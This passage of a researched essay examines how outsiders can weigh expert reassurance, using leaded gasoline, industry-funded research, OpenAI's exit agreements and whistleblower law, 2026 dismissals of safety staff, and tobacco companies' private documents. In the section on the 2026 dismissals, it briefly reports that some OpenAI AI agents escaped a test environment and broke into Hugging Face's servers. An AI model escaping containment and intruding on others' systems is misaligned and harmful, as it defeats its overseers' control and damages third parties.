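Some of the reassurance was also less independent than it looked. Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist at the Ohio Department of Health, had written an unsigned editorial for the association's journal that cited reports of "complete safety". Readers did not know he was a consultant to Ethyl. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University had studied the fuel for the company. Nine days before the conference, he wrote in confidence that he was convinced there was some hazard.

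### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a new, publicly funded study, to be finished by January 1926 if possible. A committee of seven eminent scientists led it. Their report, in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), covers 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where people had used the fuel longest.

The investigators compared 77 drivers whose cars ran on leaded gasoline with 36 whose cars did not. They also compared 57 garage workers and fuel handlers who were exposed to leaded gasoline with 21 who were not. They examined another 61 men from factories full of lead dust to check that their methods could detect lead poisoning. The doctors and laboratory staff did not know which group each man was in.

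In both groups of drivers, 12% had stippled red blood cells, a possible sign that the body has absorbed lead, and the amounts of lead in their faeces were practically the same. The exposed garage workers had absorbed somewhat more lead. About 15% of them passed more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with over 80% of the men from the dusty factories. None of the drivers or garage workers had definite symptoms of lead poisoning, and the committee saw "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided it was properly regulated.

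This was careful work, and better than anything the industry had paid for, but it could have missed the harm. The study included 134 exposed men, with a median exposure of about two years. If the fuel had given recognisable lead poisoning to 1% of people exposed for that long, there was a 26% chance (0.99 to the power of 134) that none of the 134 would have it. One per cent of the US population was more than a million people. The study included no women or children, and a clinical examination could not have detected a loss of a few IQ points.

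The committee knew most of this. It warned that its sample was small, that its time was short, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further study, but Congress never did. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for the research instead, under Public Health Service supervision.

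### Kehoe's argument

Over the following decades Kehoe developed a full defence of leaded gasoline. Nriagu (1998) reconstructs it in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. The defence runs roughly as follows.

1. Lead occurs naturally in the environment, so everybody absorbs some, and a certain amount in the body is normal.
2. The body adjusts. Volunteers who took in lead usually reached a balance at which they excreted as much as they absorbed.
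3. Lead is harmful only above a threshold. Kehoe put it at 0.08 milligrams per 100 grams of blood for young children, and thought air safe to breathe with up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s had a little over 1.
4. The public is therefore well within the safe range, and anyone who says otherwise has to prove it before the government restricts a useful product.

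People had challenged the claim about natural lead at the 1925 conference. Kehoe reported finding lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline. Aub replied that he found none in normal people, and that only seven of 26 patients with amputated limbs had any in their bones. Most of those seven, he said, turned out to have been exposed to lead. Howard Haggard of Yale concluded from Kehoe's own figures that if everyone had lead in them, everyone had been exposed.

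Kehoe's measurements were probably sound. The government's chemists soon found small amounts of lead in ten workers from their own laboratory, who also had no known exposure. But nobody had an uncontaminated person to compare them with. In Kehoe's animal experiments, dust from returned cans of the additive had contaminated the control animals and ruined the comparison, yet he assumed the controls in his human studies were normal.

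His argument about proof is harder to dismiss. Nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe, as an industry scientist pointed out in 1975, and a society that demanded such proof would have few products. But a rule that waits for critics to produce evidence works only if they can do the research. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, argues that Ethyl could not lose, because either the fuel was harmless or proving the harm would take decades, during which the industry would control most of the information.

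### One laboratory

The lead industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research, and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary, with the university paying the rest. He was medical director of Ethyl at the same time. He became president of two national associations in occupational medicine and industrial hygiene, and much of what doctors knew about safe levels of lead came from him.

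Kehoe openly told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that most of the research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory, with money from the makers and distributors of the additives. In a letter to his university's president, he called the laboratory the only source of new information on health standards for lead. An outsider who consulted ten experts in 1955 would mostly have heard Kehoe's data ten times, a severe case of correlated opinion. Meanwhile, Americans burned more than six million tons of lead in gasoline between 1926 and 1985.

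### Patterson and Needleman

The first effective challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. He had needed a laboratory clean enough to keep out stray lead, and through that work he had learned how much lead there was everywhere else.

In 1965 Patterson estimated that the typical American had at least 100 times the natural level of lead in their blood. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about 1/2,000 of the level in cities. If he was right, the people Kehoe considered normal were all contaminated. Patterson also argued that classical lead poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects, and that doctors might be unable to detect the milder ones or trace them to lead.

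Patterson's measurements removed the main reason for assuming that existing lead levels were harmless. They did not show that anybody was ill, and a defender of the industry could accept them all and still maintain that the threshold was where Kehoe had put it.

Patterson did not depend on the lead industry, although the American Petroleum Institute had funded some of his earlier research. The institute stopped funding him, and he also lost a contract with the Public Health Service. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air, though few people knew more about the subject. The following year, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline. Hanson, who coordinated the proposal, had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation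 to Remove Lead*. The agency's case relied on biochemical changes at blood lead levels of around half Kehoe's threshold for children.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist then working in Boston, looked for the harm directly. Teeth store lead, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from first and second graders in two nearby towns. In 1979 they compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose teeth had low levels. The high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test, although doctors had not diagnosed lead poisoning in any of them. Teachers rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported more problems with attention and behaviour in those with more lead in their teeth.

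A doctor examining one child could not have noticed a difference of four or five IQ points. Detecting it requires comparing groups of children, and nobody had done that with a sensitive enough measure of lead exposure when the experts of the 1920s declared themselves satisfied.

Needleman was a university researcher with no ties to the lead industry. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked for the industry's side in a lawsuit accused him of scientific misconduct, and he had to defend the 1979 study at a public hearing before his university cleared him. *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008) warns that researchers who find that a valuable compound is dangerous may face such charges or be removed from government review panels. He is understandably hostile to the industry, but his main finding held up in later research. Type Investigations (2000) reports that average blood lead in the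 United States fell by more than 75% once leaded gasoline had virtually disappeared.

### What the experts' calm was worth

Suppose an independent expert had a 90% chance of being calm about leaded gasoline if it was harmless and a 30% chance if it was harmful. An outsider who starts with a 50% probability of harm and hears one such expert express calm should lower that probability to 25%.

Now suppose a funder has filled 90% of the posts in the field with people who will be calm whether or not the fuel is harmful. The chance that a randomly chosen expert is calm is then 99% if the fuel is harmless and 93% if it is harmful. Hearing one calm expert lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of harm only from 50% to 48%. Hearing more experts hardly helps, since the same funder chose most of them.

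Under these assumptions, dissent is equally strong evidence however many posts the funder has filled. The funder's experts never express worry, so a worried expert must be independent. Independent experts are seven times as likely to worry if the fuel is harmful (70%) as if it is harmless (10%), so one worried expert should raise the outsider's estimate that the fuel is harmful from 50% to about 88%. The real figure would be lower, because dissenters can have their own reasons for speaking. Still, the outsider of 1925 should have given more weight to Hamilton than to several of Ethyl's consultants, and could have worked that out without knowing any toxicology.

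### How funding can bias an honest field

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how a company can shift a field's consensus even when nobody in the field is corrupt. An outsider therefore doesn't need to believe that Kehoe sold his opinion, which may not be true.

Their example is a class of heart drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to see whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and some others measured whether heartbeats became more regular, which took days or weeks. The drug companies funded Morganroth, who had held this view before they approached him. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, began to report deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they continued to fund published prolifically,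 wrote the textbooks and sat on government panels, and their way of testing became standard. A large trial in 1989 then found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, or more.

Holman and Bruner turned this into a simulation with 20 researchers who choose between two treatments. The company's drug works 45% of the time and the other treatment 50%. Researchers use different methods, so each sees success rates somewhat above or below the true ones. They run trials, share the results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of an existing researcher, most often one of the more productive. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make its drug look good enough, but the money never changes anyone's methods or beliefs.

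Company funding changes who trains the next generation of researchers. For example, suppose a field has 20 researchers who each run 75 trials a round. Four of them use methods that favor the drug, and the company pays each of those four to run another 100. These four are 20% of the field, but they now run 37% of the trials and train about that share of newcomers. Once eight of the 20 use such methods and get the same funding, they train about 61%.

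In the simulations, even modest company funding made the researchers considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment. It had no such effect if they all used the same methods, because the company then couldn't favor researchers whose methods suited it. Adding a public funder made things worse if it rewarded the most productive researchers, since the company's money had helped some of them become so productive. Public funding helped only when the funder ignored trials the company had paid for.

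This small model assumes that researchers never reconsider their methods, but many of the cardiologists whom the companies had funded later helped run the trial that exposed the drugs. Leaded gasoline doesn't fit the model perfectly either. Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines and Hayhurst's undisclosed consultancy were ordinary conflicts of interest. Kehoe's case is ambiguous, because General Motors hired him only four years after he finished medical school, and nobody can say what he would have concluded with a different employer. But Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* describes the industry as financing scientists who were willing to support it, which is selection, and Howard (2011), in a review of *The Polluters*, finds many well-meaning scientists among those who made industrial pollution possible.

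A sincere expert whom a company chose for being calm provides no more evidence of safety than a bribed one. The difference matters to an outsider mainly for politeness, since an outsider can ask who chose the expert without accusing anyone of lying.

### Fields that attract worriers

Selection can also work in the other direction. Henderson told the conference that engineers assumed "a little thing like industrial poisoning" should not hold up a great advance, while public health experts assumed that health came first. If he was right, a listener could have predicted many of the speeches from the speakers' professions.

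Henderson was a scientific adviser to the Workers' Health Bureau, a group of pro-labour activists that campaigned against the fuel. Hamilton had spent much of her career among workers with lead poisoning and did not believe that any use of lead could be made safe. People like them might have opposed leaded gasoline even if it had been harmless. If 90% of a field would be worried whether or not a technology was harmful, hearing one worried member raises an outsider's estimate that it is harmful only from 50% to 52%. Hearing one of the rare calm members is more informative. The same applies to anyone who joined an AI company because they already feared the technology.

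We know in hindsight that Henderson and Hamilton were right. A better reason to have listened in 1925 is that Henderson estimated the lead in street air with a calculation that others could check, regardless of who he was.

### Questions to ask about a group of experts

An outsider can often detect either kind of selection without understanding the science. These questions would all have been useful with leaded gasoline.

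- **What measurement would reveal the harm, and has anyone made it?** In 1925 it would have taken a long study of ordinary people, including children. The industry had no such study, and the committee said that its own was too short.
- **Who pays, and can they stop publication?** The contracts with the Bureau of Mines would have answered this, had the public been able to see them.
- **What did these people think before they took the job or entered the field?** If they already held their present view, their agreement may reflect who chose them, or what they chose to work on, more than anything they found out there.
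- **What happens to people who change their minds?** Winkle lost his contracts. A campaign group might likewise drop an adviser who decided that the product was safe.
- **What do competent people in neighbouring fields think?** Patterson owed his career to geochemistry, so the lead industry had played no part in selecting him. Somebody in that position may know less about the product, but their opinion is much less likely to have been settled in advance.

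## Check what speaking would cost them: contracts, careers and retaliation

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he had earned nearly $2 million in equity. To be sure of keeping it, he had to promise never to criticise the company. He refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as a choice between the money and his right to warn the public. Hundreds of people had left OpenAI before him, and few were talking. Outsiders who took their silence as a good sign did not know that most of those people had probably signed the same promise.

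An insider can understand a danger, hold an opinion that no employer selected for, and still keep quiet because they would lose too much by speaking. Outsiders can rarely measure how willing each side is to speak, but they can often find out what each side would lose by speaking.

### What each restraint covers

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids revealing specified information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a party, even with public information. People often call both "NDAs", which hides this difference. An engineer who has signed only an NDA may tell a newspaper that her company is reckless, but she can't support the claim with an unpublished test result. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't call the company reckless even if all her evidence comes from its website.

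| Restraint | What it can keep an insider from saying | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | Confidential facts, such as internal test results | Opinions, and criticism based on public facts |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism of the company, however true | Praise, and usually views on the technology in general |
| Trade-secret law | Commercially valuable secrets, even without a contract | Public facts, and some confidential reports to officials |
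| Equity the company can withhold | Whatever the terms of the equity forbid | Anything, for people who have none or have sold it |
| Informal career penalties | Anything that employers or colleagues dislike | Little, except for people who have retired or left the field |

An NDA probably silences insiders who endorse a warning about the technology more than those who rebut it. Its terms cover reassuring and alarming results equally, but the company can waive them, and companies like to publish good news. An NDA also makes endorsers less convincing, because they can express alarm but not give the details that would justify it. A non-disparagement agreement restrains only the manufacturer's critics.

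Trade-secret law applies whether or not the insider has signed anything. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who talks to a journalist, or who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

Informal penalties are the hardest to see from outside. A former OpenAI researcher who later ran research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, signed OpenAI's exit agreement and could not recall the financial threat ever affecting her decisions. She thought other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality, researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners, and the risk that a company would become less keen to collaborate with a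 critic or would make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

Insiders who dispute a risk can face informal penalties too. On a team where most people worry about a technology, someone who calls the worry silly may lose collaborators, so an outsider has to ask which opinion is unpopular where the insider works.

### What happened to employees who spoke

Economists have measured some of these effects in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

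The 82% figure comes only from frauds that became public. It leaves out every employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem, so it is not the chance that anyone who complains will suffer for it. But an engineer deciding whether to speak hears about the same public cases and may well expect to be treated the same way.

The same economists found that rewards matter. Fraud in healthcare often cheats the US government, and an employee who exposes it can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that employees are much more likely to speak when they stand to gain from it. An AI researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law can expect no such reward.

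In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. They compared employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor before and after the laws passed, using unaffected employers as a control group. Average ratings fell by roughly 5%, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3.

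So the earlier ratings had been a little too high. The effect may look small because Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, which already made criticism fairly safe, and because many employees probably didn't know the law had changed. The effect on claims about risk is hard to estimate, because an engineer may be unsure for years whether a product is dangerous, whereas an employee knows at once if a manager has harassed her.

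### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid many of its staff largely in equity that they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. The papers they signed on joining gave them 60 days after leaving to sign a "general release". If they did not, OpenAI could cancel their equity, including the vested part, which they had already earned. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, and few new recruits seem to have thought about this requirement.

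When employees left OpenAI, they found that the release also required them to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who broke the promise would be liable, without limit, for any damages the company incurred. They also had to keep the terms secret forever. Willison quotes the first report on the agreement, published by Kelsey Piper in Vox in May 2024, which said that merely acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, so a departing employee had a week to decide whether to risk what could be millions of dollars.

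The secrecy clause was the most harmful part for outsiders. An outsider who knows about a gag can allow for it, as in the device example, but one who doesn't will find the silence far too reassuring and have no reason to suspect a mistake. In 2024 people could see that senior staff were leaving OpenAI, but they had to guess why. Piper's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, says some of the guesses were that OpenAI had forced the staff out or that the staff were protesting against a dangerous secret project.

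The agreement became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign it and somebody leaked hundreds of pages of documents to Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox had found language in the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity that gave OpenAI almost arbitrary power over it. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on those papers, though this does not prove that he had read them closely. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

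On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its standard exit contract. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from that contract and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz noted that the release did not cover people whom OpenAI had also promised not to disparage. The release also did not free anyone to reveal confidential information.

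OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat could still have worked, because the people deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would not carry it out.

### Asking former staff whether they were free to speak

After the reversal, the public still could not tell who remained bound, so two users of an online forum proposed "non-disparagement canaries". The idea came from warrant canaries, statements on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If such an order arrives, the company is forbidden to reveal it but can delete the statement, and attentive readers will notice. Former OpenAI employees who were not bound could likewise say so publicly, which would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound.

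The proposal came with a list of former staff, over 500 of whom might have signed the agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released from it. At least 12 people on an early version of the list worked on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. The forum users thought it was hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI if they could not legally criticise a leading AI company.

Several readers objected that most people would not reply anyway. Piper commented that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, and that most people who got the company's email had made no public comment. Another former employee suggested that some saw remaining legal risks, some were still deciding what to say, and most did not want to criticise OpenAI or join a public controversy. OpenAI had released one person from the promise not to criticise the company but apparently not from the promise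 to keep the agreement secret, so they did not think they could announce the release and had to ask the company for permission.

Bayes' rule supports this objection. Someone who is still bound can't truthfully announce being free. If a released person has only a 1% chance of announcing it, silence is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable from someone who is bound. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that a person was bound would barely change that estimate after hearing nothing. If released people announced it 80% of the time, silence would be 1/0.20, or 5, times as probable from someone who was bound, and the estimate would rise from 50% to 83%. Five announcements out of 500 are what one would expect if OpenAI had released everybody and 1% of them had mentioned it.

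The canaries did work for some of the people under most pressure to reply. The post had originally singled out several former employees in senior policy and safety jobs. Three then said they had never signed, and a fourth said OpenAI had released her. Readers who had taken their silence to mean they were bound would have been wrong about all four.

Piper had better evidence than the list. Before the release, she had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. If the company had released only half of its former staff, chosen at random, the chance that all six would be among them would be under 2%. Her contacts were not a random sample, though she could see nothing that set them apart. Even so, their private answers were better evidence than the public silence of 495 people.

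### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned of serious risks from AI, up to human extinction, and argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they added, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

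1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

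The fourth demand is the most contentious because it would let employees publish confidential information once they decided that the other routes had failed. A company could reasonably fear that someone would misjudge this or leak material that helped a competitor. But without this option, an employee whose board and regulator both ignored a warning would have nowhere else to take the evidence.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that current employees saw more risk in speaking openly than former ones did, even after the company dropped its non-disparagement clause.

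Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the accusations were thin. In the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason for the lack of detail. People forbidden to give details would have written a vague letter, but so would people with none to give. So the vagueness is weak evidence either way, and the letter is better evidence about the penalties for speaking than about the danger of the technology.

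### What the law protects

American law still gives AI staff limited protection. There is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most state laws also protect only reports of illegal acts, with New York as an exception.

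California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It protects employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But the danger must be "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may therefore have no protection under this law, and anyone who goes to the press has none.

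In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees in private companies. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, not proof that anyone had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal but think it misses some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

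By early December 2026, Congress also had three broader AI safety bills or drafts before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws, so California's protections could remain in force alongside them.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or when the public is in imminent danger. But it protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover warnings about dangers that the AI Act does not regulate. It is also unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco.

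None of these laws can do much about informal penalties. A court can order a company to take someone back, but it can't make other laboratories want to hire them.

### Three dismissals in 2026

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

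OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. A week later, it insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

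In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. The dispute with Wang was about an executive's email account, which she could read because of her recruiting work. By their account, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do, and when she opened a sensitive email by accident she told the executive within minutes. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and quotes him as writing, "Talking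 to METR was my job."

More came out at the end of the month, when 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. People use disappearing messages both to hide misconduct and for ordinary privacy. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

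Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were at the time. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can sincerely enforce a rule that its staff didn't know about. The dismissals are also poor evidence on whether OpenAI's models are dangerous, because a company would probably dismiss people it believed had mishandled secrets either way.

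The dismissals are better evidence about the cost of speaking, and here it matters less who is right. The remaining staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside safety researchers, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what contact was allowed. Cautious employees who don't know what is allowed may avoid even permitted contact, so unclear rules can suppress more speech than strict ones. Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral witnesses, wrote that their former coworkers were already afraid to speak. The dismissals are unlikely to have made anyone more willing to do so.

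California's law would probably not have helped them, because METR and Redwood are neither public authorities nor managers at OpenAI. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in such a position can prove retaliation, and that other employees notice.

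Some ways of speaking out at OpenAI still carried relatively little risk. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on AI safety, and signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. A later section covers that petition and the resignations of 2026.

### Costs on one side and costs on both

Suppose 1,000 insiders are evenly divided over a risk claim, and 3% of each side would speak if there were no penalty. A penalty then cuts the speaking rate to 0.6%. The table shows how many statements an outsider would expect to hear and the conclusion a simple head count would suggest.

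| Who faces the penalty | Endorsers | Rebutters | Apparent share who believe the claim | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| Believers only | 3 | 15 | 17% | 6% to 39% |
| Both sides | 3 | 3 | 50% | 19% to 81% |

If both sides have equally much to lose by speaking, fewer people speak but the count isn't biased. The outsider's best guess is still right, and the wide interval correctly reflects how little data there is. When only believers have something to lose, the count is biased, and the outsider can't tell this from the interval, which excludes the true figure of 50%. An outsider who knew how much less readily believers spoke could correct the count with the speaking-rate formula. One who knew only that believers had more to lose should at least treat 17% as too low.

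This correction applies to what insiders believe. The gag itself is weak evidence that a firm has something to hide, because firms with safe products also dislike bad publicity and lawsuits. Suppose that 60% of firms with a dangerous product would gag their staff, and 50% of firms with a safe one would too. If the probability of danger was 20% to begin with, learning that a firm uses a gag raises it only to 23%. OpenAI put the non-disparagement clause in its standard exit papers rather than saving it for people who knew something alarming, so an employee's signature is almost no evidence of what that employee knew.

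What people say after a gag is lifted is better evidence. In the Glassdoor study, ratings fell after the laws changed, so the NDAs had been holding back some criticism. When OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement clause in May 2024, most of them still made no public criticism. That is slight evidence against the idea that the clause alone had been holding back a lot of criticism. It is much weaker evidence about what they had seen inside the company, because their confidentiality agreements still applied.

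## Compare public statements with private ones: the tobacco companies

Confidential papers sometimes come out decades after they were written, when a court orders a company to hand them over or an employee leaves with copies. Outsiders can then compare what insiders told the public with what they told each other. Tobacco is the best-documented case. Litigation has brought out millions of pages of the companies' internal documents, according to *Trust Us*, a report on the industry by the campaign group ASH.

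This check compares insiders' public statements with what they said when they did not expect to be quoted, in memos, internal research and remarks to trusted visitors. A chemist has less reason to pretend to another chemist in the same trade than a spokesman has to a reporter, so if the two accounts conflict, the private one is usually the better guide to what insiders believe.

### The evidence by 1953

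Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Doll and Hill (1950) provided stronger evidence in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, which compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with similar patients who had other diseases. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. Although nearly all the men in both groups smoked, the odds that a man was a smoker were 14 times as high among the cancer patients.

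In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely read magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year, researchers at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. In December 1953 the heads of six major US tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed to fight science with science, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* says that John Hill, who ran the firm, had persuaded them that they would do better to fund research than to shun it.

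### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies took out a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers nobody had proved that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Clarence Little, a prominent geneticist, became its scientific director.

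On its own, the advertisement was almost worthless as evidence, because the companies would have published it whether or not they believed it. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who heard the government's case against the companies, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that before 1964 they recognised internally the growing evidence that smoking caused disease. She also found that they had begun a joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her as writing that they "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents". She did not hold the smallest defendant, Liggett, liable. An appeals court upheld the main ruling in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

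Kessler also found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. An executive who signed the advertisement ten years earlier could therefore have had honest doubts. But Weatherall and colleagues write that the industry's own research had already established a link between smoking and health risks. Even honest doubt would not justify telling smokers that the product was safe.

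### What three visitors heard in 1958

In April and May 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, toured the United States and Canada to find out what researchers there thought about smoking and cancer. They met research staff at the cigarette companies, people from the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and its board of scientific advisers, and scientists at universities and institutes. They then wrote a report for their colleagues at home, and a copy survived in the files of British American Tobacco.

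Everyone they met except Harry Greene, a pathologist at Yale, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The visitors defined causation loosely, as any chain of events that ended in lung cancer and had smoking as an indispensable link. Someone who thought that smoke merely made the lungs vulnerable to something else would have counted as agreeing.

The visitors chose whom to see, so this was not a survey. Still, if only half of such researchers had believed in the link, the chance of finding at most one doubter among even ten would have been about 1%. The Americans had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to fellow tobacco scientists, and the visitors' employers would have preferred to hear that there was no link.

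The visitors also spoke to staff at Liggett, which had stayed out of the research committee. The staff said that the committee had achieved little, that nearly all the projects it supported had no direct connection with smoking and lung cancer, and that it had discredited itself by constantly repeating "not proven". Privately, they accepted that there was a strong case against tobacco. They meant to avoid public comment until their own research gave them something to offer, so their silence did not reflect a lack of concern.

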